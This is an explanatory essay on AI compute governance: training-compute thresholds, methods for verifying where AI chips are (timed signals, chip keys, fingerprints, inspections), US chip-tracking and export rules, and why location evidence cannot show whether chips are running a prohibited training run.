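# Knowing where AI chips are versus knowing what they compute

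## Chips, training runs and limits on compute

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, gives Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper lines, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. Policy proposals often use one Hopper chip, the Nvidia H100, as a unit of measurement.

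Governments that want some control over the most capable AI systems have taken an interest in AI chips because, unlike datasets and algorithms, chips are physical objects that can't easily be copied. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

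A government that knows where a chip is may still not know what it is computing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip location and verifying compute workloads as separate research gaps. A workload is a job that chips run, such as a training run or serving a chatbot. Location verification provides evidence only that a registered chip is in or near its declared place. Checking compliance with a rule against certain training runs also requires evidence about the workload.

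### Training and inference

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is computation that changes the weights. The chips run a piece of text through the model to predict what comes next (the forward pass). They then compare the prediction with the real text, work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust every weight slightly. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

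Inference means running a model to produce outputs without changing its weights. When someone asks a chatbot a question, for example, the chips do only forward passes.

The same chips can be used for both training and inference. An H100 that runs a chatbot on Monday can be part of a training run on Tuesday if its links to the other chips are fast enough, and switching it over only requires different software. The line between training and inference is also less clear than these definitions suggest, and people disagree about what should count as training.

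### Why the count is in FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Total FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that must calculate a training run's total compute describe two common methods. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. For many large language models, the total is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight per token on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. Training a model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

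The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10^15. In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation.

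Regulators could have counted chips, money or months, but FLOP stays comparable when a faster chip comes out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, that an outsider can check it without seeing the model's design, and that it tracks the cost of the run, so a limit affects the richest developers and not small ones. Most importantly, FLOP correlates with capability. Across 231 language models that Epoch AI compared, larger training runs produced models that were better at predicting the next token.

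The relationship between compute and capability is loose and changes over time. Erben and colleagues concede that total compute is a poor predictor of performance on any individual task, and that the link has weakened as developers get more out of models after the main phase of training. According to the treaty proposal described below, better algorithms also cut the FLOP needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in a little over two years. FLOP is a reasonable proxy for now, but any fixed number in a law will become outdated.

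### Two compute limits

The European Union has a compute threshold in force. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission text, current to 27 July 2026), regulators presume that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

Crossing the 10^25 line is legal but triggers scrutiny. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may then argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

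Providers also count their own training compute. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A company could therefore in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25. An error of that size is tolerable when crossing the threshold leads to paperwork and testing, but it would be much less tolerable if crossing it led to a ban.

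*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers hold that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave anything smaller unrestricted. To help enforce these limits, it would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

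The strict line is deliberately low because, according to the proposal, nobody knows at what size training becomes dangerous, and setting the line too high would be far worse than setting it too low. By the estimates used in the proposal, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid new runs at the scale of models that anyone can already download. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist.

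Erben and colleagues, by contrast, advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The hundredfold gap between the two recommendations mostly reflects different goals. Erben and colleagues want a regulator with limited staff to closely examine the ten or twenty most advanced models, while Scher and colleagues want nobody to train a more capable model.

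The largest AI training runs now use far more compute than both thresholds in the treaty proposal, and more than the EU's. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the EU threshold and 500 times the threshold for the proposed ban. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Developers often publish too little for a direct estimate, and Epoch AI then has to infer the compute from the model's performance, so the true record may well be higher.

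### A site of 10,000 chips

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they achieve 35% of the peak. The site would then take about 33 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

- Peak speed of the site: 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 FLOP per second
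- Speed achieved: 10^19 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- Time needed: 10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^18) ≈ 2.86 million seconds
- In days: 2.86 million ÷ 86,400 ≈ 33 days

The answer depends on the assumed 35%. At the 50% that the Commission uses in its examples, the site needs 23 days. At the full peak, which no real run achieves, it would need a little under 12. The H100's 10^15 operations per second is its speed with 16-bit numbers. It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a verifier who wants a safe lower bound would have to halve those times.

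The same calculation gives the time needed to reach the other figures, for this site and for the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

| Total training compute | What it marks | 10,000 chips at 35% | 16 chips at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval needed above this (treaty proposal) | 48 minutes | 21 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban above this (treaty proposal) | 3.3 days | 5.7 years |
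| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption | 33 days | 57 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 (estimate) | 4.5 years | about 2,800 years |

The 16-chip cap achieves its main purpose, because a cluster that small would need almost six years to break the ban, which is too long to be practical. It is less effective at the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which developers must seek approval. Someone with 16 chips could pass that threshold in three weeks with no inspector nearby, so compliance would depend largely on honesty or informants.

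A lower limit also requires more frequent inspections. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, an inspector who visits the 10,000-chip site every two weeks will arrive while a forbidden run is still going. If it is 10^24 FLOP, the operator can start and finish a forbidden run between visits.

Ten thousand chips is a modest number. At the price quoted above, they would cost about $310 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could pass 10^25 FLOP in about 11 hours.

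### Operators, verifiers and declared sites

The operator is the company or state that runs the chips and has to show that it complies, in this case the company running the 10,000 chips. The operator need not be the model's developer, since many developers rent chips in someone else's data centre. The EU's duties fall on the provider of the model, whoever owns the hardware.

The verifier is the party that checks the operator's claims. It could be a national regulator, an international body or a rival state. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to check each other independently, since neither would rely on the other's word.

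The verifier starts with a chip register, which lists chips with their owners and declared sites. A data centre is declared if its operator has reported it to the verifier, and undeclared otherwise. In the example, the site is declared and the register lists its 10,000 chips correctly.

An operator who wants to do prohibited training, meaning training that a law or agreement forbids, has two broad options. It can do the work at a declared site and describe it as something else, or it can build a site that the verifier doesn't know about. Erben and colleagues draw a similar line between checking the compute that a provider has declared and finding training runs that it has not. But their distinction is between runs, and an undeclared run can take place at a declared site. In the example, the register would still be accurate after 33 days of such a run.

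### Two meanings of facility monitoring

People who write about these rules often call for monitoring facilities, but they mean different things by it. Erben and colleagues recommend monitoring large compute clusters, meaning that regulators should keep a database of known clusters, with their size and owners. Scher and colleagues use "monitored facilities" for places where inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips.

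Outside detection means finding or assessing a data centre from beyond its fence. Large data centres are hard to hide because they take up land, draw a great deal of electricity and give off heat. Epoch AI already tracks them with satellite images and building permits. A state can also use intelligence work and records of chip sales. These methods can find undeclared sites and give a rough idea of their computing power, but they cannot easily show whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

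On-site monitoring places inspectors or instruments inside a declared data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions two possible instruments, power meters that register any attempt to tamper with them and devices that measure the traffic between chips. On-site monitoring gives the verifier some chance of learning what the chips are doing, but only at sites it knows exist.

Remote monitoring and on-site inspection can be combined. In a challenge inspection, the verifier suspects a site based on outside evidence and demands access. The two methods still differ in their costs and in how they intrude on the operator, who has little reason to object to a satellite overhead but good reason to worry about strangers near machines that hold its trade secrets.

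Better checks on what chips compute could reduce the need for on-site monitoring without removing the need to locate the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will in time allow fewer inspections. They do not expect these mechanisms to remove the need to find the chips, because an owner whose chips nobody has located can decline to install the necessary update.

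## What a location check shows

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that it cannot reliably track a chip after its first export. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly helped, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of chip tracking by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

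Most work on checking chip locations is a response to smuggling. A verifier enforcing a limit on training would need the same methods, because a chip register is only useful if someone can check that the chips are at their listed locations.

### Company statements and site visits

The cheapest method is to have the company holding the chips sign a statement, sometimes under oath, listing them and their site. This works fairly well for a large firm that has a lot to lose from a prosecution, but badly for people who planned to lie from the start. For example, the US Justice Department accused one group of falsifying paperwork and inventing contracts to get Nvidia chips into China. Space Daily's *Nvidia reports off the charts demand for AI chips* recounts the department's claim that about 400 A100s (the generation before the H100) went to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January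 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

A site visit is harder to fake. An inspector goes to the data centre, reads the chips' serial numbers and compares them with the register. But the operator has to let the inspector in, and the result holds only for the day of the visit. It also depends on the register being accurate.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, illustrates the problem with lists. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of those chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has proved the allegation. Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with the firm by saying that Nvidia had studied all its deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Bloomberg has since reported that Nvidia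 understated its Megaspeed sales to the US government by about 50,000 chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). If that is right, an inspector working from the disclosed sales could find every chip on the list and still miss about 50,000.

At the December hearing, Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still looking. He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after its attempts to inspect some shipments were obstructed. Nvidia says the block began in the summer of 2025. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment with Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the following eight months, according to a New York Times investigation that The Business Times in Singapore published as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

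Huang used to argue that diversion was implausible because the servers are as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant. According to the same investigation, Taiwanese authorities have since charged a group, including an Nvidia employee, with using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle such systems to China.

Checks after delivery were not routine either, even for legal sales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party* reports congressman John Moolenaar's account that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, knew of no such checks on the H200 chips the company sold to China under licence.

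### Timing a reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advises against relying on GPS to locate chips remotely. According to the paper, a GPS signal can be faked for about $200, and the real signal often does not reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS preferred to locate chips by timing a message.

The verifier sets up a landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a message over the internet, the chip replies, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

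d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. We divide by two because the signal travels out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km in total, and the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark.

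The chip is probably much closer than that. The formula assumes a perfectly straight cable, no queues along the route and a chip that answers instantly. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and each departure from them delays the reply.

The operator can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because a busy network can also cause delays. For this reason, it makes sense to send many messages from each landmark and keep the fastest reply.

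Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the chip's listed location is from the places the verifier wants to rule out. Suppose the register lists a chip in Kuala Lumpur and the verifier wants to know that it isn't in China. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur is enough to show that the chip isn't there. A chip listed in Hanoi is much harder to check, because the Chinese border is only about 150 km away. The reply would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds, which requires a landmark in or very near the city and a chip that answers quickly. Several landmarks in different directions narrow the area further, because the chip has to lie within range of all of them.

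IAPS treats checking whether a chip is outside the restricted countries as separate from, and easier than, determining where the chip is. It considers the first ready to implement soon, but says the second still has unsolved technical problems. It estimates that timing methods are precise to between 10 and 1,000 km.

An adversary with money can exploit how the verifier converts time into distance. Many schemes assume typical internet speeds to get a tighter estimate than the formula above. Suppose a verifier assumes that traffic moves at half the speed of light in fibre, so that a 10-millisecond reply means 500 km. An operator who leases dark fibre, which is unused cable, can send replies at close to full speed, so a chip 1,000 km away appears to be about 500 km away. The verifier can avoid this by always assuming the fastest possible signal, but this makes the circle larger. A strict verifier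 should also allow for radio links, because radio waves travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. The 10-millisecond bound then grows to 1,500 km, which still rules out China for the chip in Kuala Lumpur.

### Keys and fingerprints

A fast reply proves that something near the landmark answered. To show that it was the registered chip, the scheme uses a secret cryptographic key, which modern Nvidia chips already contain for proving their identity. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the landmark checks the signature against a matching public key. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot replay an old answer.

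The operator could also put an ordinary computer next to the landmark and have it forward each message to a chip in another country. This fails because the message has to travel to the distant chip and back, and the delay reveals the forwarding.

A stolen key defeats the scheme. If the operator extracts the key from a chip, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the random numbers with the correct timing and signature while the chip works in Shenzhen. The speed of light limits where the key can be, but the verifier only assumes that the chip is in the same place.

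In their 2026 paper *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel argue that adversaries with physical access to a chip could extract its key. Because a stolen key can be used on any computer, they propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead, a measurable physical trait unique to that chip. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy.

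That result is encouraging, but it is a long way from a working system. A method that misidentified one chip in a thousand would probably make no mistakes in a test of a few dozen, but it would produce about 100 false alarms each time a verifier checked a fleet of 100,000. The chip also has to return its fingerprint as part of the timed reply. Otherwise a distant chip could supply the fingerprint with no time limit while a nearby computer sent the timed reply. Every millisecond the chip spends producing its fingerprint adds 100 km to the distance bound at fibre speed, so a slow measurement would be useless for a place like Hanoi.

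The methods support quite different entries in a chip register:

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | On this date, this company claimed that these chips were at this site | Anything the company leaves out |
| Site visit | Chips with these serial numbers were in this building on the day of the visit | Models and data, if the inspector only reads serial numbers |
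| Timed signal with a chip key | A device holding this chip's key was within this distance of the landmark when it replied | The exact address, and all models, data and code |
| Timed signal with a fingerprint | This physical chip was within that distance when it replied, provided nobody can imitate the fingerprint | The same |

The timed signal is designed to protect privacy. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the software would confirm a chip's region to within about 50 miles without revealing to anyone which models the chip trains or what data it processes. IAPS says its scheme does not allow unilateral monitoring because the chip's owner has to take part. If a chip never answers, the verifier therefore gets no location and must decide how to respond.

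### What Georgetown's researchers concluded

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is the most thorough public assessment of these options. It compares them on four criteria: whether the verifier can confirm the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists tampering, and how easily the verifier can repeat it. Timed signals and physical inspections did best, ahead of other ways of geolocating a chip, inventory software, video inspections, and schemes in which owners mail chips in. CSET recommends a central system of timed signals, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. It expects the signals to cost less than inspections in the long run because they scale better to large numbers of chips.

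CSET's overall judgment is lukewarm. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the checks have significant, underappreciated shortcomings that limit their net value.

Earlier cost estimates vary widely. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme against smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The later estimate probably covers landmarks close to most big data centres, which would often be unnecessary for checking only that a chip is outside China. The top of that range is only about the price of 400 H100s. A demonstration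 on H100s used servers rented from Google, which suggests that some of the network need not be new.

A chip may change hands several times, and each new owner has a reason to say nothing if it goes missing. CSET therefore wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. CSET recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under its proposal, companies would choose their own method at first, and BIS would decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

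### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips before export. As introduced, it covered products in two export-control classes, 3A090 and 4A090, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The text also bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that would impair the chip.

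The bill accepts on-site audits, inventories, and certifications by American-headquartered companies that keep secure control of the chips as alternatives to timed signals. Supporters present this as a concession to "air-gapped" data centres, which have no outside network connection. But a company could then comply using the kinds of evidence that CSET rated lower, and a regulator might have strong and weak results in the same register.

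The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put it in the final defence package. Congress had not yet passed that package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The version in the package requires a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A separate bill deals with Chinese firms that rent chips in other countries.

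The industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that the result would be easy to fake, according to former staffers whom Semafor interviewed and Freedom Bunker cites. The industry also worried that foreign customers would distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that the checks would help exports, because the government could allow more sales to friendly countries if it could see where the chips went.

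Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the House bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's position. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is an interested party, and he said that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

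Some independent evidence supports the narrower claim that the technology exists. Foster said in May 2025 that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips, and the outside experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed. The H100 demonstration also supports the claim. The industry is right that nobody has tested such a system at scale, and the problem of stolen keys lends some support to Nvidia's warning about fakes. Such a system can probably be built, but a determined smuggler could probably still fool it.

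### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as optional software for companies that manage large numbers of chips. The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can view it on a dashboard.

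Fleet Intelligence records how chips are used as well as where they are. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs reports that it tracks how busy each chip is, how much memory bandwidth and power it uses, and how well the links between chips perform, along with temperatures and software versions. These figures might offer clues about the workload, but they do not include the model or its data. The software can't switch a chip off or change what it does.

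Accounts differ somewhat on who sees the data. According to Jacobs, the information goes to Nvidia's platform, and Nvidia could see if chips turned up in a forbidden region. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. The customer sees everything. The US government sees what comes up in an audit, and Nvidia's descriptions of those audits mention the chips' identity and location but not the usage figures.

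An optional tool does little against smuggling, since a smuggler can decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia began to require Fleet Intelligence of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November it said it would also require the tool of some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, so that BIS could audit their chips. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at that point, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is fewer than the number said to have been smuggled to China in 2024.

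The evidence is stronger for newer chips. Fleet Intelligence can check cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips (Nvidia's two latest generations) are genuine and correctly configured, but it lacks this check for Hopper chips such as the H100, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A report that passes the check shows that a genuine, identified Blackwell chip was running and that the software placed it at a certain location at a certain time. A report on an H100 shows only that software on the operator's own server reported this information.

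Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect, exactly how auditors will confirm a location, or what happens to a company that refuses. If a company removes chips from a site that uses Fleet Intelligence, the chips' reports should stop or change, which would give BIS a reason to investigate. Chips whose buyers never installed the software, such as those that a shell company bought and shipped on, would send no reports, so moving them would not produce this warning.

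## Why location leaves the use of registered chips open

If every chip at the 10,000-chip site passed its location check, the register and the timing results would be the same whether the chips had spent the past 33 days serving a chatbot or training a model past 10^25 FLOP.

The argument has four steps:

1. Location evidence shows which chip answered and roughly where it was.
2. A training ban is about what chips compute.
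3. The same chips in the same place can do permitted work or prohibited work.
4. An operator can therefore pass every location check and still break the ban.

A location scheme accurate to one metre instead of 100 km would still show only which chip was where and when, not what it was computing. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

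The argument depends most on the same chips being able to do both training and inference. For now, most chips that run AI models can, as MIRI notes in its *Summary* of its research on verification. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the treaty proposal with the 10^24 limit.) So if an operator says its chips are only doing inference, somebody has to check. For chips that cannot do the prohibited work, location evidence can be enough.

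This gap may not matter much if large training runs are hard to disguise. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. He thinks it would be very hard for an operator to do that while pretending to use the chips for something else.

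He is probably right about violations of that size. If the 100,000 chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 35% of peak performance, five months of work would total about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But they would pass the treaty proposal's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours, and an operator can hide eight hours of work much more easily than five months. Checks on use therefore matter most when the limit is well below the scale of today's largest runs.

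Researchers who design verification schemes tend to treat where chips are and what they compute as separate questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating AI chips and verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run as separate goals with separate methods. The verifier finds the chips, rules out facilities that could not support a large run, and then checks what the remaining ones are doing. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but most of the techniques in the report needed years of further research.

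*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, also separates the problem of bringing chips under a control regime from the problem of preventing violations once they are there. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, likewise lists moving chips into monitored data centres as a separate measure from verifying that they do no prohibited training.

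### Chinese firms and rented chips

Since the United States began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more Nvidia chip capacity to Chinese companies. The chips stay in Malaysia or Singapore, and the customers send jobs and receive results over the network. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

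If someone moves a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen, a location check may detect the move because the chips stop responding or respond too slowly. But if a Shenzhen company rents the server in Malaysia, the chips still respond from the expected location. Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation over possible diversion, also rents out computing power. Investigators could ask both whether any chips left its data centres and who used the ones that stayed, but location evidence would help answer only the first question.

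Outsiders often cannot tell whether a Chinese company used smuggled chips in China or rented chips elsewhere. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. His post is weak evidence, and even if he is right, it doesn't show which the companies did. Renting broke no US rule at the time, according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

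US export controls already took some account of who received the chips. In May guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or with an ultimate parent there. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Renting avoided the licence requirement because the data centre company received the chips and the Chinese customer received only computing power.

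On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule that covers both the diversion of chips and the renting of their computing power. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, but exempts American companies with data centres there. It also requires overseas data centres to get a licence if they supply large amounts of computing power to firms with headquarters in China. Earlier controls concentrated on the physical movement of chips, while the new rule also covers who uses their computing power, according to 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, a report for the South Korean outlet iNews24.

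The licence requirement starts when a data centre gives such firms access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units (989 × 16), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, and computing power that reaches a Chinese firm through a middleman counts too.

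A customer just below that line could still do a large training run. At 35% of peak, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks and 10^25 in a little over 14 months. 박 reports that the total covers a single data centre or several linked ones, which seems to allow a customer to rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers. The rule is meant to limit how much American computing power Chinese firms can use, so enforcing it doesn't require identifying individual training runs, whereas enforcing a training ban would.

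One exemption does depend on the workload. It covers commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use, if they meet certain conditions. The same chips could train a language model for the same customer, so BIS can't enforce this exemption using an address and ownership records alone. It would have to rely on the customer's word, the data centre's records or some technical check on the workload.

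The November rule controls renting indirectly, through licences for the chips a data centre imports or transfers. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions, according to Head Topics. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting itself, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The House of Representatives has passed the act 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl. In early December several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill.

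Even if Congress enacts both this bill and the Chip Security Act, the US government will mostly learn where chips are and who has access to them. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, the customer's nationality would matter much less, because an American company running its own chips in Texas could break the limit as easily as a Chinese company renting them in Malaysia.

### Too few chips to break the rule

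Location evidence does show the maximum possible use. A verifier who knows how many chips a site has can calculate the most computation the site could do in a given time by applying the earlier hardware formula with utilisation at 100%. If that maximum is below the limit, the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips were doing.

Over a year, one H100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. A site with 31 of them therefore cannot pass 10^24 in that time, and a site with 316 cannot pass 10^25. But a single H100 running at full speed could pass the treaty proposal's approval threshold of 10^22 in less than four months, so even for a site with one chip, location alone cannot show whether the threshold was passed.

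Exceptions also weaken the ceiling. The draft treaty on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency approve some larger runs, such as those for medical technology or self-driving vehicles (Article IV). If a site has permission for one run above 10^24 FLOP, a verifier must find out whether it did that run or a different one.

Small sites can also work together. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each have 1,600 chips in total, which at 35% of peak performance would reach 10^24 FLOP in three weeks. In practice they would need more time or more chips, because links between sites are much slower than links inside one building, though distributed training techniques are improving. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor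 even relatively small data centres.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic. It estimates that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes and that technicians would have to visit each one, so potential whistleblowers would have many chances to notice it. The treaty would also begin by moving most existing chips into tracked sites, leaving few to hide. This argument is persuasive for a very large secret run, but less so for one just above 10^24 FLOP, which needs far fewer chips.

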